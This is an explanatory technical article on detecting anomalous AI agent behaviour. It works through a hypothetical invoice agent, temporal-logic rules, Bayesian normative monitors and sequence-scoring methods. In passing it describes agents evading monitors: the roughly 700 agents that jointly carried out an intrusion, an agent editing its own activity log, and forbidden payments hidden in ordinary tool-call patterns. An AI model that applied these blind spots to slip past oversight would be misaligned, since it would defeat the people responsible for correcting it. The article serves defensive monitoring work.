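# Detecting anomalies in AI behaviour when the model of normal behaviour is incomplete

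## What an anomaly monitor can and cannot tell you

Anomaly detection compares what a system does with a description of what it normally does, and raises an alarm when the two differ by enough. The method comes from computer security. Dorothy Denning published the classic version in 1987, according to *Intrusion Classification*, a page from Purdue University's COAST security research group. Companies now apply it to AI agents, software that carries out tasks for people with little supervision. Failures can be serious. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that roughly 700 OpenAI agents worked together in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that none looked suspicious individually.

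An anomaly monitor compares behaviour with a description of what is normal. That description is incomplete because its builders have a limited number of past records and written rules that do not cover every case. The monitor will therefore flag some behaviour that the rules permit and miss some that they forbid.

### Agents, sessions and logs

An AI agent is a system that perceives its environment and acts on it with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach a goal. This is close to the wording in the OECD's *What agentic AI is and does*. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, adds the ability to plan and to affect real-world systems. Many current agents combine a language model with surrounding software, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the "harness". The harness passes input to the model, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results.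 A tool is any program the model can use in this way, such as one that searches a database or makes a bank transfer. Each use of a tool is a tool call.

Our example is an invented agent that pays a company's invoices. It reads an invoice, looks up the matching purchase order, checks the supplier's record, makes the payment and enters it in the ledger. A session is one run of an agent on one task, from the request to the last action, so here each invoice gets its own session. A trajectory is the ordered record of a session's steps, such as messages, tool calls and their results. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), which presents a small anomaly detector for agents, formally defines a trajectory as a sequence of action steps s₁, s₂, …, sₙ intended to fulfil a user's task T. The task belongs in the definition because the same steps can be right for one task and wrong for another.

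Trajectories come from logs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent log as a semi-structured record. Developers add code to the agent that writes log entries as the agent runs. Part of each entry has a fixed form (the type of operation, the name of the language model, which operation started which), and the rest is free text, such as the user's question or the model's reply. Anthropic uses "trace" and "trajectory" as two names for one complete record. The data company Snowflake separates them in *Beyond the Prompt*, where the trace is the underlying record of events and the trajectory is the sequence of objectives, decisions and actions that a detector reconstructs from it. Snowflake's distinction is useful because the reconstruction can be wrong even when the raw events are recorded correctly.

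A log can also differ from the state of the world. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message says the booking succeeded. A monitor that reads only the messages would treat the session as an ordinary booking whether or not the database contains a reservation. Arora lists an agent editing its own activity log among the behaviours that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss.

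### From a log to an alarm

In a pipeline common to the studies reviewed in *LLM4Log* (2026), a program splits the log into sessions or time windows, encodes each one so that it can be compared with others, and computes a score or a label. The encoding keeps only some properties of each session, called features. The invoice agent's monitor uses a crude encoding that keeps only the pattern of tool calls, meaning which tools the agent called and in what order. It discards amounts, supplier names and bank account numbers.

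The anomaly score is a number that grows as behaviour departs further from the model of normal behaviour. This model is a description, learned from records or written by hand, of what a system does when nothing is wrong, and is separate from the language model inside the agent. The past sessions from which the builders derive it are called the reference data. If the monitor sees only patterns of tool calls, a simple choice would be to score each pattern by its rarity in the reference data, so that common patterns score low and absent ones score high.

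The monitor raises an alarm when a session's anomaly score exceeds a threshold, *t*. In symbols, this condition is *A*(*f*(*x*)) > *t*, where *x* is the session, *f*(*x*) its features and *A* the scoring rule. The builders choose *t* using calibration data, which are other past sessions kept apart from the reference data. A model fits the data it was built from better than it fits new data, so a threshold set on the reference data would be too low.

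Google's recent product for monitoring agents works in layers. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, fast statistical models search the logs and traces for unusual sessions. A further layer analyses the flagged sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation, and another can examine individual tool executions and their parameters. This saves money, but a session that looks ordinary to the statistical models may never get the closer analysis. Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (2026) explains that the analysis runs outside the live execution path, so it does not delay the request under analysis. An application can compare a finding's severity and probability with configured thresholds and block later tool calls, but by then the agent may already have taken the action that triggered the alarm.

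### Anomaly and violation

An anomaly is behaviour that departs from the model of normal behaviour. A violation is behaviour that breaks a rule or exceeds what someone authorised. Behaviour can be either one without being the other. The rules come from a specification, a written statement of what the system may, must or must not do. Without a specification, no behaviour can count as a violation. COAST makes the same point about break-ins, which exist only relative to a security policy. Even ten thousand records of what an agent did in past sessions do not show what it was allowed to do.

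Anomaly detection would be simple if every violation were also an anomaly. In *An Application of Pattern Matching in Intrusion Detection*, Kumar and Spafford (1994) identify this as a main premise of the method and explain why people find it plausible. An outsider who breaks into an account does not know the owner's habits and will probably act differently. This reasoning applies less well to an agent that breaks a rule itself, because no outsider with different habits is involved. Kumar and Spafford then list the four combinations of intrusive or not and anomalous or not, each with a probability above zero. For the invoice agent, the four combinations are as follows.

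| | Usual | Unusual |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted** | The agent pays a regular supplier after finding the purchase order and checking the supplier's record. | A finance manager asks the agent to pay a customs bill in yen, and it calls a currency tool that appears in no past session. |
| **Forbidden** | The agent makes the same tool calls in the same order, but pays into a bank account that nobody has verified, which the specification prohibits. | The agent opens the payroll file and e-mails it to an address outside the company. |

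The monitor's score can help distinguish only between the columns. The two payments in the "usual" column have identical patterns of tool calls, so *f*(*x*) is the same for both, and so is *A*(*f*(*x*)). Any threshold that flags the payment to the unverified account will also flag every routine payment. In the "unusual" column, the yen payment and the stolen payroll file may both score high, and we can't tell from the scores which one the company wanted.

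Better features can move a session from one column to the other. For example, if the builders add the destination account to the encoding, the payment to an unverified account may well become unusual. Only a change in the specification, or in what someone authorised, can move a session between the rows.

Google's example of an inventory agent shows how quickly people move from calling behaviour anomalous to calling it harmful. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. Help Net Security notes that such a session may involve no errors and no explicit policy violation. The statistical layer flags the session for call volume and repetition, which are fair grounds for calling it an anomaly. The reasoning layer then labels it systematic scraping and rates the finding critical. That label rests on a judgement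 about purpose and harm, and a shop that is happy for customers to browse its whole catalogue could reasonably reject it. One recommended remedy is an authorisation check on bulk access, which amounts to writing the missing rule.

Violations can look normal in several ways. Arora mentions an agent that uses an authorised tool for a purpose nobody intended, and slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic enough to trigger an alarm. Kumar and Spafford describe intrusions that consist of many separate activities, none anomalous by itself. Scoring whole sessions can sometimes catch violations that scoring single steps would miss, but violations spread across several sessions or agents can still escape detection.

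Misuse detection, as Kumar and Spafford call it, aims at the rows directly. Someone writes down the pattern of a known attack, and a program searches the records for it. This finds only attacks that somebody has already described. The main argument for anomaly detection is that it needs no such list, so a violation that nobody foresaw may still be unusual enough to raise an alarm. The alarm establishes little, however. Snowflake tells its reviewers to treat a finding as an input to an investigation rather than a conclusion about authorisation or intent. There is also a philosophical reason for this caution, since counting how often something happens cannot settle whether it should.

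Four quantities describe how well a monitor does, and all of them depend on the rows of the table:

- The false alarm rate is the share of permitted sessions that raise an alarm. An alarm on the yen payment counts as false, although the monitor was right that the session was unusual.
- The detection rate is the share of violating sessions that raise an alarm.
- The base rate is the share of all sessions that are violations.
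- Precision is the share of alarms that turn out to be violations.

### The invoice agent in numbers

The builders of the invoice agent's monitor have 10,000 past sessions as reference data. Reviewers found no violations in these sessions, but they could have missed a forbidden payment that looked like all the others. The reference data contains 300 patterns of tool calls that occur exactly once. The builders have another 1,999 sessions as calibration data.

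The live system in this example runs 5,000 sessions a day, and one of them is a violation, so the base rate is 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%. No real company would know this figure, but we assume it here so that we can calculate how likely a given alarm is to indicate a violation.

### Why the model of normal behaviour is incomplete

Each of the 300 patterns that occur once in the reference data would be absent if the builders had missed a single session. The data therefore probably omits other normal patterns.

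Some legitimate work is also rare. A healthcare security leader quoted in Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* described authorised users who log in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. One quarter's records might not show anyone returning after such a long gap, so a monitor that relied on them would flag these users when they came back. An invoice agent also has rare but legitimate tasks, such as making corrections at the end of the financial year or processing a refund from a bankrupt supplier.

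When the company gives its agent a new tool, every session that uses the tool has a pattern absent from the reference data, even if the work is legitimate. These new patterns aren't always harmless, though. Arora warns that an agent's scope can grow as it gains access to more tools and systems, without anyone reassessing whether that access still suits its original task.

More records help with rare work and fresh records help with new tools, but neither helps when the features omit a difference that matters. Kumar and Spafford describe two computer users, one who works only from nine to five and one who often logs in at night. A late login is odd for the first and routine for the second, so a model that does not separate them will get one of them wrong. With agents, the missing feature is often permission. Wang and colleagues treat permission information (access scopes, granted privileges,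 constraints on what an action may touch) as a separate item that a logging system may or may not record, and they do not accept the agent's identity as a substitute. The task can also be missing. A log entry shows that an agent opened a file, but without the assignment it is harder to tell whether the agent had a reason to.

The specification also has gaps. Kumar and Spafford concede that any definition of an intrusion is imprecise, because a security policy's requirements do not always translate into a definite set of actions. Arora sees companies deploying agents without clearly stating what the agents may do, so their monitors have to check behaviour against "a vague, unwritten sense of 'good behaviour'".

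### The steps of the work

Building and running a monitor involves the following steps, and the later ones depend on choices made in the earlier ones.

1. Decide what counts as normal: which past sessions belong in the reference data, for which tasks, and under which rules.
2. Score departures in logs of actions. For the invoice agent this means comparing patterns of tool calls.
3. Score departures in the language model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. These may differ between two sessions whose logged actions look alike.
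4. Estimate what the model of normal behaviour leaves out. The quantity of interest is the missing mass, the probability that the next normal session is of a kind absent from the reference data. The 300 patterns that occur once are the evidence for it.
5. Set the alarm threshold, here with the 1,999 calibration sessions. The usual guarantees require exchangeability, the assumption that old and new normal sessions could be shuffled without changing their joint probability.
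6. Review the alarms. Reviewers have limited hours, and with one violation in 5,000 sessions they can expect to spend most of them on permitted work unless false alarms are very rare.
7. Judge whether a departure is a violation. The reviewer now needs the specification, the assignment and the record of who authorised what, none of which the anomaly score contains.
8. Test the monitor and keep it current. Normal behaviour changes over time, which is called drift, and a model built from last year's sessions gradually comes to describe a system that no longer exists.

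## Deciding what counts as normal

The builders of a monitor can learn what is normal from records of past behaviour, or they can write a specification of it. Researchers in computer security have tried both. Dorothy Denning's 1987 model uses records to build a statistical profile of each user, which might cover how often they log in and which programs they run. It compares each new log entry with the matching profile, reports entries that do not fit, and updates the profiles as habits change. The design does not depend on the type of computer or the kind of attack.

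In 1997, Calvin Ko, Manfred Ruschitzka and Karl Levitt took the other approach, specification-based detection. They studied Unix programs that run with more privileges than the person who starts them, so that a flaw in the program can give an ordinary user control of the machine. UC Davis' *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* uses specifications because these flaws are subtle and hard to find, and a monitor that searches for known attacks is no help until somebody has found them. A monitor with a description of what the program should do can detect a departure from it without knowing which flaw made the departure possible.

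Written rules work from the first day and don't raise an alarm just because permitted work is rare. If the specification allows payments in yen, the invoice agent's first yen payment won't be flagged. A reviewer also learns which rule the agent broke, whereas a high anomaly score may come with no explanation. Records take less work to collect, since the agent produces them anyway, and they capture many habits that nobody would think to write down. However, builders who use them have to assume that nearly all of the recorded behaviour was acceptable.

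### Checking rules while the agent runs

Runtime verification checks whether a running system follows written rules. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, contrast it with model checking, which examines every execution a system could produce and so needs a precise description of the system. Runtime verification examines only the executions that occur, which suits AI agents because nobody has a precise description of how the language model inside one will behave.

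The monitor has to judge a session before it ends, and a plain yes or no would be misleading. An agent that has kept a rule so far may break it at the next step, or it may have reached a point where it can no longer break it. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts. For a rule φ and the trajectory so far, *u*, they are:

- **Violated**, if no continuation of *u* satisfies φ.
- **Satisfied**, if every continuation of *u* satisfies φ.
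- **Undecided**, in all other cases.

A program can translate φ into a finite-state machine whose states each carry one of these verdicts. The machine reads the trajectory one event at a time and moves between states. Bauer and colleagues show that their construction produces the smallest deterministic machine for the rule, and that this machine gives its verdict as soon as the outcome can no longer change.

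Suppose the specification for the invoice agent contains three rules:

- **Purchase-order rule:** the agent must not pay before it has found a matching purchase order.
- **Account rule:** the agent must never pay into a bank account that nobody has verified.
- **Ledger rule:** after every payment, the agent must make a ledger entry before the session ends.

The next step is to write the rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating how events may follow one another. This is easy to get wrong. Bauer and colleagues give the example ¬*p* U *init*, which means that nothing bad (*p*) may happen until the program has called its *init* function. Here ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The obvious version of the purchase-order rule would be ¬*pay* U *order*. But U also requires the second event to happen eventually, so an agent that finds no purchase order and rightly declines to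 pay would break the rule. The correct formula is (¬*pay* U *order*) ∨ G ¬*pay*, where ∨ means "or" and G means "always", so the agent must either find the order before paying or never pay.

The account rule is G ¬*unverified*, where *unverified* is a payment into an unverified account. For the ledger rule, we add an event called *end* and assume that the agent does nothing after it. Without *end*, the rule would require only that a ledger entry eventually follow each payment, and the monitor could never decide it, because a missing entry might still arrive and another payment might always follow. With *end*, the rule is G(*pay* → (¬*end* U *ledger*)), which means that whenever the agent pays, the session must not end until the agent has made a ledger entry.

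Here is the monitor's output for one short trajectory:

| Step | Purchase-order rule | Account rule | Ledger rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the invoice | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 2. Finds the purchase order | Satisfied | Undecided | Undecided |
| 3. Checks the supplier's record | Satisfied | Undecided | Undecided |
| 4. Pays into an unverified account | Satisfied | Violated | Undecided |
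| 5. Enters the payment in the ledger | Satisfied | Violated | Undecided |
| 6. Ends the session | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied |

The ledger rule stays undecided at step 5 because the agent could still make another payment and fail to record it. A later version of the logic splits "undecided" into "possibly true" and "possibly false", which would distinguish step 4, where an entry is outstanding, from step 5, where the ledger is up to date.

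At step 4, the account rule flags a payment that the monitor of tool-call patterns could not distinguish from a routine one. It succeeds partly because it uses better information, namely the account number and a list of verified accounts. However, it flags the payment only after the agent has made it. To prevent the payment, the software around the language model would have to submit each requested tool call to the monitor before carrying it out.

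### Acts that the rules do not cover

Suppose the agent notices that the phone number on an invoice differs from the one in the supplier's record, and it updates the record. None of the three rules mentions phone numbers, so the agent can do this without breaking any of them. The update may be useful, but it may also enable fraud. If the new number belongs to a fraudster, a clerk who later rings the supplier to confirm a new bank account will reach the fraudster instead.

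The company could treat anything the specification does not expressly permit as a violation. This works for a Unix program with one narrow job. It is harder for an agent, which, as Help Net Security points out, may choose steps that nobody specified and use systems that the person who assigned the task never touches. Listing every permitted step would remove much of the reason for having an agent. The opposite default, permitting everything not forbidden, would allow the phone number update. A more practical choice is to have the learned model score acts that the specification neither permits nor forbids, and then ask a person. The model would give the update a high score if agents rarely make one.

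Language model developers publish specifications of how their models should behave. The two best known, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, both contain material that a monitor's builders can use. The Model Spec ranks instructions by their source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer who builds a product, then the user's. By default, text that the model reads while using a tool has no authority. If an invoice contains the sentence "please use our new bank account from now on", the agent should treat it as information about what the supplier wants, not as an order. Anthropic's constitution includes a short list of things Claude must never do, whatever anyone tells it.

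Much of the remaining text cannot be checked mechanically. A runtime monitor needs events it can recognise in a log, and no log entry corresponds to "harmful", "reasonable" or "what the user would have wanted". Even the ranking of instructions is only partly checkable. A program can look up who sent a message, if the log recorded it, but deciding whether two messages conflict requires understanding both. Anthropic's constitution also relies more on the model's judgement than on fixed rules, so two careful readers could disagree about whether a session complied with it. Another language model can apply such a text to a trajectory, but its verdict may be wrong, whereas the verdicts in the table follow from the formulas and the recorded events.

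These documents also have to apply to every user, so they don't cover details such as purchase orders. Someone at the company has to turn a general principle, such as staying within one's authority, into a rule about specific events, such as "payments above €10,000 need a manager's recorded approval". Engineers need help with this from accountants who know why the approval exists and lawyers who know when it is compulsory.

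### A probabilistic model of acceptable behaviour

The rules above can't represent uncertainty, such as that a payment is probably acceptable for this supplier but less likely to be just after a change of bank details. A group at Utrecht University has proposed a model that people write, like a specification, but that uses probabilities, like a learned model.

Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, objects to learned monitors. An AI system that assesses loan applications is already a statistical model of how loan decisions are made, so a monitor that learns from data on the same process is only a second model of it. What people consider fair may not appear in those data, and then neither model will contain it. Onnes concludes that people have to supply the expectations from outside. The resulting normative model prescribes what the system should do, whereas a learned model describes what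 usually happens.

The objection is stronger for agents, because the reference data usually record the agent's own behaviour. If the invoice agent skips the supplier check in 95% of sessions, a learned model will classify skipping it as normal and may even flag the few sessions in which the agent correctly performs the check. A normative model classifies skipping the check as wrong however often it happens.

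*Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems* (Onnes, Dastani and Renooij, 2023) represents norms with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. Experts can build one by hand and read it afterwards. The network contains the AI system's input *i* and output *o*, along with context *c* that the system may not have, such as a particular hospital's treatment protocol.

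The monitor then needs a number that shows how badly the output fits. The probability of the input and output together would be a poor choice, because a patient with a rare set of symptoms would get a low value whatever the system recommended. Onnes and colleagues instead measure how much the input lowers the probability of the output:

IOconfl(*o*, *i* | *c*) = log [ P(*o* | *c*) / P(*o* | *i*, *c*) ]

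The value is positive when the output is less probable given this input than it was beforehand. *Normative Monitoring Using Bayesian Networks* (Onnes, Dastani and Renooij, 2023) argues that a fall in probability is not necessarily what the monitor should flag. It proposes flagging an output when the measure exceeds log(*r* · P(*o* | *c*)) rather than zero, where *r* is the number of possible outputs. Substituting the definition of the measure reduces this test to P(*o* | *i*, *c*) < 1/*r*. The monitor therefore flags an output if the network gives it a lower probability than it would have if all outputs were equally likely.

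Suppose the invoice agent can either pay or hold an invoice, so *r* = 2. The network gives paying a probability of 0.9 for this supplier, and adding the invoice's details lowers it to 0.7. The ratio 0.9/0.7 is about 1.29, which has a positive logarithm. A threshold of zero would therefore flag the payment, even though paying is still more probable than holding. Under the newer threshold, the monitor would flag the payment only if its probability fell below 0.5.

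Onnes and colleagues tested the idea on an existing network for diagnosing heart disease in babies, which specialists at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London had helped build. They simulated the AI system by removing the context from this network, which was the baby's age and whether it had lacked oxygen at birth. For each of 40 inputs, they checked the simulated system's most likely diagnosis in six contexts, giving 240 cases. An older conflict measure, which also counts conflict within the input, flagged 28. The new measure flagged 12 with a threshold of zero and five with the newer threshold. Only one case appeared in all three sets. One of the five was a diagnosis of Fallot, a heart defect, which the monitor flagged only for babies in the youngest age group who had lacked oxygen at birth.

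The experiment shows that the choice of measure and threshold matters a great deal, but it doesn't show which choice is best, because nobody had established which of the 240 diagnoses were unacceptable. The network is also an odd test of a normative model, since it encodes how diseases and symptoms occur together and contains no hospital's rules. Onnes and colleagues leave the question of how to get norms from experts to future research. That may be the hardest part, because an accountant can say that a payment needs approval but may not know what it would mean for the payment to be 70% acceptable.

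### How companies define normal today

Most companies already use past behaviour in some form to decide what counts as normal. For a November report, Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software, surveyed 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. According to IT Brew, 87% said their teams had put behavioural baselines (models of normal behaviour, in our terms) mostly or fully into operation, but 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents. Help Net Security reports that nearly half rated their organisations not at all effective at establishing and maintaining such baselines for agents, while about two in five rated theirs very or extremely effective.

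These figures come from a company that profits when customers worry about the problem, and they are based on what respondents believe about their own employers. Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. About 72% of respondents thought their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from software identities than from people, yet only about half had baselines for AI agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins. The survey is reasonable evidence that security teams find agents hard to characterise, but weak evidence of how well any team's monitor works.

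Patricia Titus, Abnormal AI's field chief information security officer, told IT Brew that companies often lack a good inventory of their agents because they deployed them before the controls were ready. She recommends listing every agent and giving each one an owner, who would define what is normal for it and help set its limits. The advice is sound, although a vendor has reasons to give it. Without an owner, nobody can say whether the updated phone number was acceptable.

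### Choosing what to compare a session with

The builders of a learned model have to decide which past sessions to compare a new one with. They could use sessions by the same agent, by the same kind of agent, on the same task or for the same user, and the choice can change whether the new session counts as normal. For example, a payment in yen is new for our invoice agent. If the company's Tokyo office runs a similar agent that pays in yen every day, the payment is ordinary for that kind of agent.

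An agent's own past behaviour is the closest baseline, but comparing against it won't reveal a fault that has been there from the start. An agent that has always skipped the supplier check will look odd only when compared with agents that perform it. Comparison with similar agents also fails when they all run on the same language model and share the fault. Some agents have almost no past behaviour to compare against. A security chief quoted by Help Net Security described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. In such cases, a security team may see the network traffic and still struggle to tell which agent produced it.

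Grouping by task helps the monitor recognise work that is rare overall but normal for its task, such as a year-end correction, which would look strange if compared with ordinary invoices. Grouping by user, as Denning did, can show that a request is unusual for the person who supposedly made it. The monitor can only use these groups if the log records the task and the user.

Combining all of these gives the closest comparison but leaves too few sessions in each group. If the builders divided their 10,000 reference sessions evenly among 50 task types and 10 users, each group would hold 20 sessions, and much permitted work would look new. A sensible compromise is to start with a broad group and split it only where behaviour clearly differs. The monitor can also score a session against more than one group, which helps a reviewer see where to look when, for example, a payment is unusual for the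 user but common for the task.

### Coverage and contamination

Reference data also need to cover the range of legitimate work. If a system handles 5,000 sessions a day, a sample of 10,000 sessions from two consecutive days in the middle of a month would miss the month-end rush and work done only once a year. A random sample of 10,000 sessions from the past twelve months would be much more varied, but it would still omit some normal behaviour, and the builders need to estimate how much.

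They can also create sessions by running the agent in a test environment on examples of every task they can think of. This lets them include rare cases, such as the refund from a bankrupt supplier, without waiting for them to occur, and check each session as they make it. However, real users will think of tasks that these sessions don't cover. Live records have the real mix of work but may contain violations.

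In our example, the 10,000 sessions probably include at least one violation. With a base rate of 1 in 5,000, we would expect two. If sessions are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − (4,999/5,000)^10,000, or about 86%. A learned model would count any violation that the reviewers missed as normal.

The damage depends on what the violations look like. Two payments to unverified accounts, made with the usual tool calls, change almost nothing, because the monitor could not have caught that kind of payment anyway. The damage is greater if both violations share an unusual pattern. Suppose the agent e-mailed the payroll file to an outside address in two of the reference sessions, and the reviewers missed it both times. This pattern occurs twice in the data, while 300 patterns occur only once. A monitor that scores patterns by rarity would then rank the next payroll theft as less suspicious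 than a legitimate task the agent has done only once before.

A good first step in removing violations from the reference data is to run the written rules over it. The account rule would find both payments to unverified accounts. The rules would miss the stolen payroll file, because none of the three covers e-mail. To find it, somebody has to read the rare sessions. There are 300 patterns that occur once and some more that occur twice, so this would take one person a few days. Deleting the strangest sessions before building the model would be a worse first step. It would remove some violations, but also rare legitimate work that was already in short supply, so false alarms would increase.

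## Scoring departures in logs of actions

After choosing reference sessions, the builders of a monitor need a scoring rule, the *A* in *A*(*f*(*x*)) > *t*. The five main approaches are to count short sequences of actions in a new session that are absent from the reference data, calculate how improbable the session is, measure its distance from past sessions, check whether it lies outside a boundary drawn around them, and measure the error in reconstructing it.

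### Unseen short sequences

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, proposed a very simple rule. They monitored system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, for example to open or read a file. Their algorithm records which calls follow each call one place later, two places later and so on, up to *k* places. It then goes through a new run and counts the pairs that it has not recorded. For a run of *L* calls, the score is the share of pairs that are new:

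*A*(*x*) = mismatches / [*k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2)]

In the paper's worked example, *k* = 3 and the normal run is *open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close*. If a second run differs only in having *open* instead of *mmap* in fourth place, four of its 3 × (8 − 2) = 18 pairs are new, so the score is 22%.

With *k* = 1, the algorithm checks only consecutive calls. Here it scores the invoice agent's yen payment, with its new currency tool:

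| Tool call | Pair formed with the previous call | In the reference data? | New pairs so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read invoice | None | – | – |
| 2. Find order | Read invoice → find order | Yes | 0 of 1 |
| 3. Check supplier | Find order → check supplier | Yes | 0 of 2 |
| 4. Convert currency | Check supplier → convert currency | No | 1 of 3 |
| 5. Pay | Convert currency → pay | No | 2 of 4 |
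| 6. Enter in ledger | Pay → enter in ledger | Yes | 2 of 5 |

The session with the yen payment scores 40%. In another session, the agent might pay an ordinary invoice, then open the payroll file and e-mail it to an outside address. If past sessions include opening a file and e-mailing it, but never opening a file straight after a ledger entry, only one of the six pairs of consecutive actions is new. The theft then scores 17%, so any threshold low enough to catch it also flags the yen payment.

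Pairs can reveal a missing step. If the agent has always checked the supplier before paying, skipping the check creates the new pair "find order → pay". But pairs can miss a new combination of familiar steps. Suppose that in some past sessions the agent checked a supplier's record and then changed the supplier's bank details, while in others it started by changing bank details at finance's request and then paid. If the agent now checks the record, changes the bank details and pays, every pair is familiar, even if it has never done all three in a row. A larger *k* would catch this but would also cause more false alarms.

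Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a Unix mail program. They sent 112 artificial messages designed to cover its normal uses, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct entries in the database. With a window of six calls, other programs scored between about 5% and 32% against this database. Attacks on sendmail and the printing program lpr scored between 0.3% and 4.2%. A forwarding loop, in which two accounts keep sending each other the same message, involves no intent to harm but scored 1.8%, higher than several of the attacks.

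The zero scores for normal sendmail runs are weak evidence about false alarms, because the researchers had added every mismatch from their normal messages to the database. They expected the method to miss intruders who use someone else's account, and attacks in which the program makes its usual calls while somebody interferes with its files. The method ignores the arguments of each call, so it would give the invoice agent's payment to an unverified account a score of zero.

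In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) collected normal behaviour from live use as well as from scripted runs. In *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter then compared four methods on a larger collection, which included more than 71,000 traces from a working mail server. Their simplest method, stide, looks for sequences of six or ten calls that are absent from the reference data. It counts how many of the latest 20 sequences are new and raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold. They used this local count because real intrusions had produced clusters of mismatches. A local count also prevents a long run of ordinary behaviour from diluting a short burst of strange calls.

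A variant that also treated rare sequences as mismatches did consistently worse than the other methods. This gives the invoice agent's builders a reason to doubt their first idea, which was to score every pattern by its rarity. Warrender and colleagues found no clear winner among the other three methods, and results differed more between programs than between methods. They also point out that a false alarm on one sequence in a thousand is a high rate, because a trace often has about a thousand calls and so roughly every trace would be flagged.

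### Improbable sequences

Counting new sequences treats everything in the reference data as equally normal. A sequence model instead gives each step *s*ᵢ a probability based on the steps before it. A common score is the average surprise:

*A*(*x*) = −(1/*n*) Σ log P(*s*ᵢ | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ₋₁)

Suppose that after checking a supplier, the invoice agent pays in 90% of reference sessions and holds the invoice in 1%. With logarithms to base 2, paying adds 0.15 to the sum and holding adds 6.6, although holding a doubtful invoice may be what the company wants. A step that never occurred in the reference sessions would have a probability of zero and an infinite score. Builders therefore reserve a little probability for unseen steps, and the right amount depends on how often new kinds of normal behaviour appear.

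The model can be as simple as a table of how often each tool follows each other tool. A hidden Markov model adds unobserved states, each with its own probabilities for the next action and the next state. For the invoice agent, these states might correspond to routine payments and year-end corrections. When Warrender and colleagues compared several methods, training a hidden Markov model on their largest dataset took about two months, while each other method took a few hours, and the model gave no clear advantage. Computers are much faster now, but the result is still a good reason to start with a method that needs less computation. More recently, *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes ChainWatch, a hidden Markov model that relates an agent's tool calls to six stages of an attack.

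Another option is to ignore exact probabilities and flag any action outside the most likely few. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tests a version that raises an alert when an event is not among the ten most likely to follow the previous two. The method raises no alerts until that pair has occurred 20 times, which prevents alerts based on very little data but leaves rare situations unmonitored. It catches events in an unusual order and has a high alert rate. It cannot detect unusual timing, because the score is the same whether two events are a second or a week apart.

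### Distances and boundaries

The remaining families usually start by turning a session into a vector, a list of numbers. One way is to count things. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) uses ten features, including the number of calls, the number of distinct tools, immediate repeats, and calls whose names contain words such as "send" or "delete". Another is to use an embedding, in which a neural network gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors.

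A distance score then measures how far the new session's vector *z*(*x*) lies from those of its *k* nearest reference sessions, *r*₁ to *r*ₖ:

*A*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ ‖*z*(*x*) − *z*(*r*ⱼ)‖

Comparing a session with its neighbours rather than with one overall average matters when normal work comes in several kinds. If the invoice agent handles routine payments and refunds, the average of the two may not resemble any real session, and an odd session halfway between them would look normal when compared with that average.

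*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares each run with a set of typical "modes" of normal behaviour instead of with individual neighbours. The system turns a run by one or more agents into a graph whose nodes are steps and whose arrows show the order of steps, delegation between agents and the flow of data. One neural network encodes the content of the steps and another encodes the graph's structure. The score is the squared distance to the nearest mode, and the system sets its threshold from the scores of normal runs. Zhang and colleagues report a high detection rate with a false alarm rate below 1% across three benchmarks. The normal training runs come from a separate collection, so a convincing test would also need normal runs from the benchmarks. Without them, the detector might score well by recognising which collection a run came from.

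A one-class method draws a boundary around the reference sessions and scores a new session by which side it falls on. The best-known example, the one-class support vector machine, uses

*A*(*x*) = ρ − Σ αᵢ K(*x*ᵢ, *x*)

Here K measures the similarity between two sessions, and training chooses the weights αᵢ and the level ρ. Only reference sessions on or outside the boundary have weights above zero. The setting ν limits the share of reference sessions that may fall outside the boundary. To choose ν, the builders have to guess how much of their data is contaminated or unusual.

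An isolation forest has a similar purpose, but it repeatedly picks a feature, such as the number of calls, and splits the sessions at a random value until each session is alone. Unusual sessions take fewer splits to isolate. If *h* is the average number of splits needed to isolate session *x* over many random trees, and *c* is the number expected for a typical session, the score is 2^(−*h*/*c*). *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* applies this to hourly summaries of activity, such as event counts, refused requests and the share of events outside working hours. The system raises an alert when an hour scores above 99.5% of the training hours of the same type. It processes 44,000 events a second on one processor core. Hourly counts can reveal a burst of activity at night, but they discard the order of events within the hour.

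### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short vector and tries to rebuild the input from it. Training on normal sessions teaches it to rebuild those well, in the hope that it will do badly on anything else. If ŝᵢ is the rebuilt version of step *s*ᵢ, the usual score is

*A*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ ‖*s*ᵢ − ŝᵢ‖²

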